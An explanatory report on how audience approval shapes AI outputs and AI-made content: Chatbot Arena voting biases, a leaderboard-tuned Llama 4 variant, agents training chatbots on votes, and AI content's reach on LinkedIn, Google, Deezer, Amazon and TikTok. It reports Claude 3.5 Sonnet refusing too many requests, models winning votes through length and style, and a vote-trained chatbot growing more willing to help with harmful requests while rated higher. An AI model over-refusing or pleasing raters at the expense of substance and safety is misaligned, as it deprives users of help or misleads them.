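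There is much better evidence on how real people choose between chatbot answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor asks a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The votes produce a ranking. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab uses it and that Arena's paid testing service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

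In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, surprised many people by reaching the top three on ChatBotArena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests. The refusals may have been a fair reason to vote against Claude, but the lists suggested that presentation also won votes.

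Arena's researchers tried to separate the two in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the correction. Arena normally calculates ratings that best predict who wins each contest. The corrected version also takes account of how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases:

log-odds that A beats B = (A's rating − B's rating) + (weight × difference in style)

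Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.41, and A's answers are usually longer. If we estimate from all the votes that the length difference accounts for 0.30 of this, only 0.11 is left for the ratings to explain. The corrected ratings predict that A would beat B about 53% of the time if their answers were equally long.

With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered more than any of the formatting. Li and colleagues warned that this doesn't prove voters were choosing style over substance. Longer answers may also be better, for instance when they explain each step of a calculation.

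Voters also favoured answers with a positive tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to label the tone of the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. Once the researchers controlled for length and formatting, tone had a much smaller effect than length.

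These votes favour a different kind of crowd-pleasing from the angry posts that spread on X. People who ask a chatbot for help want to feel helped, and nobody else sees the exchange, so they have little reason to vote for angry answers. A model trained on these votes would be more likely to produce long-winded, enthusiastic answers than outraged ones.

### A model tuned for the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, where it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version gave longer, more engaging answers than the public version and used an expressive, emoji-filled style that the public version lacked. According to The Decoder, the special version dropped to fifth place when the correction for style was switched on.

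The site published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could judge for themselves. It said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it changed its rules. The emojis may not have helped much, since Chen and colleagues found that they had almost no effect on votes.

In the autumn of 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers learn from people's votes. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chatbot, and people compared the results in blind votes. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that chose a winner. It won 57% when it was only slightly longer and 81% when it was more than about seven times as long.

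Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. With style corrected for, eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to a version that the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained from the same base model. The agents did not all respond by writing more:

| Agent that trained the chatbot | Typical answer before (tokens) | Typical answer after (tokens) | Change in rating relative to NVIDIA's version |
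|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 | 508 | +172 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 | 322 | +98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 | 305 | +6 |

Learning from votes doesn't have to produce padding. DeepSeek's chatbot had been giving answers of a few dozen words, so longer ones probably helped users, and its gain remains after correcting for length. GPT-6 Astra's chatbot kept its place with much shorter answers.

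The votes brought little improvement on tests of ability. Across the ten chatbots, the median gain was 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. One chatbot also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, with its score on a standard test rising from 2.6 to 24.5, although people rated it more highly. The agents could use other data and methods as well as the votes, so the votes may not have caused this change. Like El and Zou's experiment, the result shows that a model can please its audience more while behaving worse, this time with real voters.

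### Does correcting for style reveal substance?

Correcting for style is useful only if it moves the ranking closer to what people would value on reflection, or at least to what the models can do. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested this on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers controlled for length, other formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote the answer. Answers with a more varied vocabulary also won more often.

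Correcting for all of these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live website has its own correction for length and formatting, which moved some well-known models even further. In July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

To check whether the new order was more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't involve votes, such as hard science questions and programming tasks. Correcting for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less with all seven tests, though the differences were small enough to be chance. The full correction made it agree less with six of the seven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction.

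One explanation is that good models also tend to present their answers well, so correcting for presentation removes some of the evidence of quality. The tests are also imperfect, because a model can be good at science questions and bad at explaining a tenancy agreement. The corrected ranking is therefore more useful as a supplement to the original ranking than as a measure of substance.

Most people voted after a single question, and in those votes an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had about 16% better odds of winning. Among people who asked at least one more question before voting, the advantage was only 3%. The advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed, at 16% and 14%. Bold text may impress people at a glance and matter less once they have spent time with an answer. But people chose for themselves whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions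 or been more careful readers. To find out whether formatting itself wins votes, researchers would have to show some people an answer with formatting and others the same answer without it.

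## Does AI-made content reach more people than human-made content?

AI can produce an endless supply of posts, songs and videos, but that doesn't guarantee them an audience. Headlines about AI taking over the internet usually cite its share of new items, which measures supply. AI's share of views, streams or search results is a better guide to what people see, and engagement per item compares the average AI-made item with the average human-made one. AI can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

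Suppose AI makes 90% of the videos on an app and gets 60% of the views. Most of what people watch is then AI-made, but the average human-made video gets six times as many views as the average AI-made one, because humans make 10% of the videos and get 40% of the views. The general calculation is:

relative reach of an AI item = (AI's share of views ÷ AI's share of uploads) ÷ (humans' share of views ÷ humans' share of uploads)

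The answer here is one sixth, where 1 would mean that AI-made and human-made content do equally well. Hardly any service publishes all four figures, so the evidence is piecemeal, and many of the pieces come from companies with something to sell.

### A small gain on LinkedIn

The best evidence on engagement per item comes from LinkedIn. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) collected public posts from June 2025 to February 2026. They kept only posts of at least 50 words, because AI detectors work poorly on very short texts, which left 995,629 posts by 420,288 authors.

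The researchers scored each post with EditLens, a model that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. It predicts how likely the text is to belong to each of four classes, from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated). If those probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the average class is 2, and dividing by 3 gives an AI score of 0.67. The average post scored 0.50.

Famous people get more likes whatever they write, so Wu and colleagues compared each post with others by the same author, which they could do for 106,968 authors. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments). The median post had 76 reactions and comments, so the gain is about one extra reaction or comment.

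Wu and colleagues found that ten surface features of the posts together accounted for 92% of the gain, and what remained was indistinguishable from zero. They estimated each feature's share by multiplying how much the feature changes with the AI score by how much engagement changes with the feature. Longer posts accounted for 60% of the gain and missing links for 34%, while requests to comment, share or follow accounted for only about 2.5%. A few features, such as extra bulleted lines, slightly reduced it. By this estimate, someone who wrote longer posts and left out links would have done about as well without AI.

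LinkedIn posts with links got 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts, and the data don't show why. LinkedIn's ranker may show posts with links to fewer people, or readers may follow the link and never return to react. Leaving out links may not help readers, though, since a link often leads to the evidence for a claim.

The authors who used AI most also wrote about different topics. The table compares the fifth of authors with the highest average AI scores to the fifth with the lowest.

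| | Lowest AI scores | Highest AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about politics | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Posts about work and employment | 12.3% | 18.9% |
| Posts that ask readers to share | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Posts that ask readers to comment | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Posts with a link | 33.2% | 12.3% |
| Average length | 144 words | 173 words |

This is a milder kind of crowd-pleasing than the political anger that spreads on X. Heavy users also gained no overall advantage from it. An author whose average score was 0.1 higher than another's got about 1.4% less engagement per post, with fewer reactions but more comments. Some of the extra comments probably came from posts that offer to send something to anyone who comments a particular word.

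EditLens makes mistakes. When Wu and colleagues ran it on 109,355 LinkedIn posts written before ChatGPT existed, it classed 6.6% as AI-generated and only 42% as human-written. It classed 23% of the recent posts as AI-generated. If it wrongly flags human posts as often now as it did in the old sample, and misses no AI posts, the true share is about 18%. Wu and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate, over 40% of long posts, from Pangram Labs, the detection company that helped to develop EditLens.

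Random scoring errors would tend to hide any relationship between AI use and engagement, but systematic errors could create a false one. If EditLens gives higher AI scores to long posts without links, whoever wrote them, then high-scoring posts may do well only because they are long and have no links.

The result would be correlational even if the detector were perfect. People may use AI to polish the posts they care about most, such as news of a promotion, which would do well anyway. Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Authors whose AI scores rose got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting period, while those whose scores fell got 6.4% less. AI may have helped the first group, but they may also have started to try harder and used AI as part of the effort. They posted 10.7% more often, but the group whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often.

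The data don't include view or share counts. A post can get more comments from the same number of readers, so the study can't show that AI-assisted posts reached more people.

### Half of new articles, a seventh of Google's results

Graphite, a search marketing agency, has measured both the supply of AI-written articles and how often they appear in search results. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, it ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted an article as AI-generated if AI had written most of it. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and about 50% in early 2025. It has stayed there since, at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

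The detectors wrongly identified 1.4% to 1.8% of pre-ChatGPT articles as AI-written. Graphite also generated 6,000 articles with three recent models, and each detector missed 2% or fewer on average. These error rates are too small to change the finding. However, Graphite didn't test articles that AI drafted and a person rewrote. Common Crawl also doesn't visit every page, so the sample only roughly represents the web.

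*How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the agency Graphite, covered the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. AI had written 14% of the articles there and only 7% of those in first place. It had written 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited in their answers.

The true shares may be even lower. Graphite used a different detector, Surfer, for this study. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of the articles Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

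The gap between 50% and 14% still exaggerates how badly AI articles do on Google, because the 14% covers ranked articles of any age and the 50% covers only new articles. If half of the ranked articles were older than ChatGPT, AI would have written 28% of the newer ones.

A larger and more recent study suggests that Google doesn't simply block AI text. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, used data from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, including the AI detector he used. About 18% of the pages in Google's top three positions were at least half AI-written. Pages that were at least 80% AI-written made up 11.7% of tenth places and 8.4% of first places, a small decline towards the top.

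Law also looked for the sudden collapses that some marketers report after filling a site with AI articles, but found no general drop in two six-month samples of pages. Pages with less AI text did appear in search results two to three times as often as mostly AI-written pages. Law thinks this is because AI pages often add nothing new or contain obvious mistakes. He also notes that sites relying heavily on AI may be newer and less established, which would hurt them whatever they published.

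Both companies earn money from advice or tools for ranking well in search, and an agency that sells something more expensive benefits from a finding that cheap articles fail. Their estimates are more credible because they are similar despite coming from different detectors. Neither study measured how many people visited the pages.

### Many songs, few listeners

Deezer, a French music streaming service, runs its own detector on the tracks it receives. According to its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, these made up more than half of all new tracks.

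AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and most of those streams were probably fake. Fraudsters upload tracks and play them automatically to collect royalties, and Deezer found that up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, real people account for about 15% of AI-track streams, or 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Their share could be higher, since 85% is the highest fraud rate Deezer reported.

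Streams also cover decades of older music, while the 90,000 tracks are all new. If music uploaded since the start of 2025 got a fifth of all streams, AI tracks would have between 0.75% and 2.25% of the genuine listening to new music. This is five times their share of all listening but still far below their share of uploads.

Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how AI music would do if Deezer promoted it like other music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to identify all three songs correctly in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, which suggests that few listeners can avoid AI songs by ear. But about one in eight people would pass by guessing at random, and only 3% passed, so the songs Deezer chose may have been misleading.

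Another Deezer figure makes AI music sound much more popular. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of people have AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. The 57% is based on about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and it counts anyone with at least one AI track. The 74% comes from a separate survey of different people.

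The 57% is compatible with AI music making up a tiny share of listening. If one track in 500 were AI-made and each newcomer had a random collection of 420 tracks, about 57% would have at least one. Real collections aren't random, and if AI tracks cluster in certain people's playlists, the overall share would have to be higher to produce the same figure. Still, the figure shows that AI music has reached many people's collections on services other than Deezer, mostly without their knowledge.

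### Self-published novels

Books are the only case with good data on sales. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 randomly selected genre novels, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They matched the books to daily sales records from a large publisher.

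Books with AI text in more than a quarter of their passages made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales in the first three months. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. The average book with substantial AI text therefore sold about half as many copies as the average book with none detected. Among the best-selling 5% of titles, the share with substantial AI text was 10%.

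The most successful AI book earned $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's cut, and one author name earned $1.7 million from eight titles. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of rare phrases that appear in a handful of older books but not on the web. These phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 38% in the 50 top-earning other books, and 19% in a comparison group of novels that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes. Readers of popular genres seem to buy familiar writing from both kinds of author, and the best-selling AI books contain the most of it.

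### What a new TikTok account sees

To see what video apps show new users, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, opened a new account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and counted those that looked AI-generated. In its *AI Slop Report*, 104 of the first 500 YouTube Shorts (21%) were AI-generated in October 2025. In *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, 294 of the first 500 TikTok videos (59%) were AI slop in May 2026.

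Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, concluded that TikTok was dramatically worse than YouTube for first-time users. But Kapwing ran the tests seven months apart, while AI video was spreading quickly, so timing may explain part of the gap. Each figure also comes from one account, as Search Engine Journal notes of the TikTok test. The apps learn from how long people watch, so a researcher who pauses on an AI video to judge it may be shown more of them.

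In the TikTok test, Kapwing counted any video with obvious AI visuals as slop, along with low-quality compilations that had clearly AI-generated scripts and voices. That definition would include careful work such as Garilao's kitten cartoons, but it would miss AI footage good enough to look real.

The tests can't show whether either app favours AI videos, because Kapwing doesn't know what share of uploads they make up. The same 59% could have any of these explanations:

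| If AI made this share of uploads | Average views of an AI video compared with a human-made one | Effect of the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nearly 6 times as many | Strongly favours AI |
| 59% | The same | Neutral |
| 75% | About half as many | Favours human-made videos |

The table relies on the new account's feed being typical of the whole app. Kapwing acknowledges this problem and suggests that the TikTok result may simply reflect the number of AI videos on the app. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but without the total number of videos on the app, it is unclear whether that explanation is right.

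A new account's feed may also differ from the feeds of established users, which depend on what they watch. Kapwing's staff checked 10,742 videos that TikTok featured under popular hashtags. AI slop made up 57% of the videos in the children's category, and humans had made only three of the 100 videos under #cartoonkids. AI slop made up about a third of the videos in science, health and history, but less than 2% in fashion, music and fitness. AI can easily supply a narrator and some pictures, but people who follow fashion probably want to see a real person wearing the clothes.

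### Why the services differ

The formula for relative reach lets us compare the services that have enough data. In the Google row, each search result counts as a view. The book row compares novels containing substantial AI text with novels containing none.

| | AI's share of new items | AI's share of what people see or buy | Relative reach of an AI item | How the service treats AI items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
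| Deezer | About 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, mostly fraudulent | 0.01–0.03 | Keeps them out of recommendations |
| Google | About 50% | 14% of articles in results | 0.16 | Doesn't ban them, but tries to demote poor pages |
| Amazon (genre fiction) | 20% | 12% of sales | 0.53 | Doesn't tell buyers which books they are |
| TikTok | Unknown | 59% for one new account | Unknown | Labels many of them |

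AI-made content does worst on Deezer, which filters it out, better on Google, which tries to filter out only poor work, and better still on Amazon, where buyers often can't tell which books are AI-made. This suggests that the reach of AI-made content depends heavily on whether the ranking system filters it. LinkedIn also fits this pattern, since AI-assisted posts there did about as well as other posts of the same length with equally few links.

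However, the services also differ in how people choose content. Deezer listeners can look for artists they already know, so an unknown AI artist would struggle there even without a filter, while TikTok users watch whatever comes next. Google's results include older pages, and Deezer's streams include older songs, which lowers AI's share on both. To separate the filter's effect from these other causes, a service would have to switch its filter on for some users and off for others. None of these companies has published such a test.

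### Does it push out human work?

Human creators may lose little if AI-made items fill half of a catalogue but attract few people. They lose more if AI takes sales from them, and more still if they then stop producing. The clearest evidence that both can happen comes from stock images, which businesses and journalists license to illustrate their work.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image platform that began accepting AI images in December 2022, except for some subjects, mainly those involving brand names, because of legal concerns. They compared changes in the subjects where AI images were allowed with changes in those where they weren't. If human artists' output fell by 20% where the platform allowed AI and by 5% where it didn't, for example, they would attribute the 15-point difference to AI. A general fall in demand for pictures would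 affect both groups and cancel out.

| After the platform allowed AI images | Change |
|---|---|
| New images per month | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Active artists | +88% |
| Artists who did not use AI | −23% |

Sales of human-made images fell substantially, and artists uploaded about 800 fewer of them a month. Buyers had more variety and bought more images overall. The average quality of new images also rose by about 2%, partly because weaker human artists left. AI displaced human artists here, but Goldberg and Lam found no sign that it displaced better work. However, they measured quality by predicted sales, which favours images that buyers are likely to want.

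AI images almost completely replaced human work in niche subjects, but human artists lost less in pictures of people, which need legal permission from the person shown. The comparison may exaggerate the effect. If artists moved their work to subjects where the platform banned AI, human output would rise there and fall in the subjects that allowed it, even if no one stopped making pictures.

Two studies seem to disagree about how AI has affected the book market. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI has diluted it, so each book earns less. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before language models arrived.

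In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the catalogue of books grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew about nine-fold. These figures exaggerate the surge in new books because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the catalogue started almost empty. If authors had published the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold by early 2026.

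A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, counting only books that sold at least one copy. For books with no AI text, this average fell in seven of eight genres between 2023's books and 2025's. Cheap AI books with few sales can't have lowered the average, because it excludes them. It rose only in the combined genre of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI had spread latest and least. The increase there was 35%.

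This pattern fits dilution, but eight genres is a small sample, and readers may have shifted their spending for other reasons. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, even though the number of AI books was already growing. A change in who writes without AI is less likely to explain the fall, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI, which should leave stronger authors in the other group and raise its average.

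Reimers and Waldfogel looked at a wider range of Amazon ebooks and measured a book's success mainly by its number of reader ratings. Monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Authors who had published before language models arrived released more books than before. A revised version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that these authors' output of books without AI stayed stable.

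Both findings can be true, because an author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each. The difference matters most to people who live on their writing, and they may take several years to give up. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the value readers get from new releases, beyond the price they pay, by about 7% in 2025, a small gain for such a large increase in the number of books.

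Human creators can also gain by using AI. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied a Chinese platform where customers commission art, before and after the sudden leak of an advanced image generator. Average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. Established artists kept most of the market. The changes in price and orders would cut revenue by about a fifth, so the three figures can't all come from the same orders. Some kinds of work probably did much better than others. By contrast, Reimers and Waldfogel cite research finding that image generators reduced output among established creators of anime- and manga-style art.

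For music, there are forecasts but no comparable measurements. A study that Deezer took part in estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. When a streaming service divides a fixed pool of money by streams, AI tracks take a share of the pool equal to their share of streams, which leaves less for musicians. That share would be less than half a percent, based on Deezer's estimate of genuine listening to AI tracks. Undetected fake streams would cost musicians more, though Deezer excludes the ones it detects from royalty payments.

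Kapwing's tests recorded what appeared in short-video feeds, so they can't show what would have appeared without AI. In the YouTube test, staff counted 104 AI-generated videos and 165 "brainrot" videos, meaning compulsive and nonsensical ones, whether or not AI had made them. People must therefore have made at least 61 of the brainrot videos. Some of the AI clips may have replaced silly clips made by people.

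## What has reduced the reward for low-substance content?

Platforms can reduce the reward for low-substance content by refusing to pay for it, showing it to fewer people, labelling it or giving users a way to avoid it. Some of these measures depend on what the content offers its audience, while others depend only on whether AI made it. A rule against AI alone would leave many "brainrot" videos earning money, because people make them too.

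The best-documented successes are Google's Panda update and Facebook's clickbait demotions. Newer measures are harder to judge because platforms have published few results.

### YouTube's payment rules

YouTube can stop paying a channel that breaks the rules of its Partner Program, through which it shares advertising revenue. In July 2025 it renamed its rule on "repetitious content" as "inauthentic content", to make clear that the rule covered mass-produced content. In July 2026 it split the rule into three categories. The examples below come from YouTube's policy page for creators.

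| Category | Can lose payment | Can still earn |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive | Characters in the same situation over and over, with the same outcome | A series with the same characters but a distinct story each time |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting | Animals in exaggerated distress, or realistic images of a fake celebrity death | AI images of a character and story that the creator invented |
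| AI personas on sensitive topics | An AI "doctor" recommending remedies | No examples given |

In Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026), a spokesperson said that the rules themselves had not changed, but the written test has. On YouTube's old page, a channel could earn money if the average viewer could "clearly tell" that its videos differed from one another. The new page also expects each video to offer "creative, educational, or other value" and excludes videos that rely heavily on "emotionally manipulative formulas". The old page already gave videos with low educational value as a bad example, so the rewrite may describe what reviewers were already doing.

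The "off-putting" category seems to cover much of the crowd-pleasing material on Facebook, such as sympathy pictures and invented celebrity news, if someone posts it on YouTube. Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that channels with too much off-putting content can lose their payments whether or not they use AI, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube explains what can stop a channel getting paid*. YouTube is therefore testing for substance in the sense of quality, as rated by its reviewers.

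Those reviewers "can't check every video", according to YouTube's page. Tubefilter puts uploads at more than 20 million a day. Spending one minute on each would take more than 40,000 people working eight hours a day. Reviewers may therefore focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time.

Checking the most viewed videos is a sensible shortcut because a few hits bring in most of the money. For the clip producer in the earlier example, 20 hits supplied almost all the income. If YouTube withheld payment for 11 of those hits, the producer would lose money even if nobody checked the other 19,980 clips.

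The main way round the rule is to make videos that differ only on the surface. A language model can write a new storyline for each video at almost no cost, which may satisfy a reviewer looking for repetition. Producers can also spread their videos over many channels. YouTube bars people who have lost payment from starting again with a new channel, but it has to recognise them to enforce this.

In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, Constantin reported. The automated accounts that AI Forensics followed collected almost as many views in a single month, so the closures probably removed only a small part of the business. They also don't show how many other channels lost their payments.

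Honest creators can lose income when reviewers or software mistake their work for mass-produced content. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) links to the case of a person with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, who speaks with an AI voice. YouTube stopped their payments, then later apologised and restored them. Constantin reports that YouTube's ranking also now favours hosts who appear on camera, which puts creators who never show their faces at a disadvantage. Series can also be hard to judge. Garilao's kitten cartoons are his own invention, which the rules allow, but a reviewer might find them repetitive if the kitten's father seems to get exasperated in the same way every time.

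### Facebook's rule on copying

In July 2025, Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to payments, and that Facebook would show everything they posted to fewer people. By its own count, Meta had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025 and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators. These figures don't show how much income Meta withheld or how many accounts returned.

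This rule targets copying, so it works best against Pages that do things like repost a comedian's clips. It does much less about AI images, because a newly generated picture of a house shaped like a rooster doesn't copy anyone's photograph. Content farms exploited the same gap when they paid people to write thin but new articles. Docot also found gaps in enforcement in the Philippines. Honest creators face the risk that Facebook will treat their commentary on someone else's clip as copying.

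### AI songs and subscription money

On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that songs made entirely by AI would no longer earn a share of what people pay for YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. They can still earn advertising money (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*).

Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business development for recorded music, told the Financial Times that low-effort music was pulling "market share and money away from human artists". But he said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far, and he declined to say how much AI music was on YouTube. Music executives had lobbied for the change for months.

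Other musicians may therefore gain little for now. The change could matter more to people who upload AI songs in bulk, because it removes one of their two sources of income from YouTube.

The rule depends on how much of a recording a generator produced. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) explains the guidance that YouTube gives to music companies:

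- A song that comes entirely out of a generator counts as fully generated, even if someone refined it over many prompts.
- A singer who records their own voice and instruments over a generated string section has made a partly generated song, which can still earn subscription money.
- Ordinary pitch correction doesn't count as generation.

A producer may therefore be able to keep the royalties by recording one simple vocal over a generated track. YouTube relies on declarations from music companies, digital watermarks and its own detection software, and can classify a track that nobody has declared. A musician whose own playing sounds generated could lose income by mistake. GeekRadar notes that the announcement gives no error rate and no timetable for royalty appeals.

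Unlike the video rules, the music rule does not depend on quality. A dull song performed by people earns subscription money, but an AI song that someone spent weeks refining does not. Kotzer reports that Tidal, another streaming service, has gone further and announced a complete ban on AI-generated music.

### The same companies promote the tools

YouTube wants to reduce low-quality AI video, not AI video overall. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). YouTube also supplies AI tools for dubbing videos and generating backgrounds, and Kotzer notes that its owner, Google, has invested in companies that provide AI-generated videos for the site.

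In Stuff's *YouTube cracks down on AI slop with new revenue* (2026), Halprin said that AI can help people make more high-quality videos, which YouTube wants to pay for, but "that exact same new tool" can also quickly produce many generic ones. Promoting a tool while refusing to pay for its worst results is consistent, but the tools reach everyone at once and reviewers have to find the bad results afterwards.

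Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that in 2026 Instagram, which Meta owns, removed an option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles. He thinks platforms have overestimated how much their audiences want AI features.

### Showing AI content to fewer people

Producers who earn commission on supplements or sell accounts don't need payments from the platform, but they still need viewers. Changes to ranking can therefore affect them even when payment rules don't.

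Several companies now limit recommendations of AI content. Snapchat says Spotlight, its short-video feed, will no longer recommend videos made wholly by AI, and YouTube says it is recommending low-quality AI music less. Deezer kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Wendel. These are all company statements, and none compares what people saw or enjoyed with and without these limits.

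Snapchat's and Deezer's filters also depend on whether AI made an item. A producer can get round them by using a generator whose output the software can't detect, or possibly by adding some human work. An independent musician who makes good songs entirely with AI loses the chance to be recommended, along with the spammers.

### Ranking a feed by the reader's values

Ranking can also use what readers say matters to them. Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter feeds by readers' stated preferences. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) asked people about broad values instead of individual posts, using Schwartz's 19 basic values, as Epstein's study of X had.

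OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Each value then had a weight between −1, for showing less of it, and 1, for showing more:

score = sum of (weight of a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

Suppose a reader gives caring a weight of 1, tolerance 0.5 and power −1. The strengths below are invented for illustration.

| Post | Caring | Tolerance | Power | Score |
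|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for food bank volunteers | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| AI image of a lonely old man asking for blessings | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Clear explanation of a tax rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boast about crushing a rival | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The boast drops to the bottom, as the reader wanted, but the fake picture ranks above the tax explanation. A post can express a value strongly without being true or useful, so this method improves substance only if substance means what readers say they prefer. Producers could also game it by adding the language of popular values to their posts. It would most disadvantage people who write plain, practical posts that express no particular value.

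Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people could recognise the feeds they had asked for. In the first, 141 X users answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. For each comparison, the researchers collected up to about 270 posts from the participant's "For You" feed and made two feeds of twenty posts. One kept X's order, and the other ranked the posts by one of the participant's most important values. Participants had to say which feed contained more of that value.

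The 141 participants chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of these, 52 got all four of their comparisons right, whereas guessing would have produced about nine. People recognised the feed ranked by caring 90% of the time, but the one ranked by "respect", meaning not upsetting others, only 47% of the time.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Each person could move a maximum of one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. People who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for people who changed more than one. More control therefore made the result harder to recognise, although participants with more sliders didn't report significantly more effort.

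For the 47 people who could use every slider, the new order had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. But a randomly shuffled feed would also have a correlation near zero with X's, so this figure does not show that the new feeds were better. The weights people chose support the conclusion better, because on average they matched people's questionnaire answers moderately well (a correlation of 0.39).

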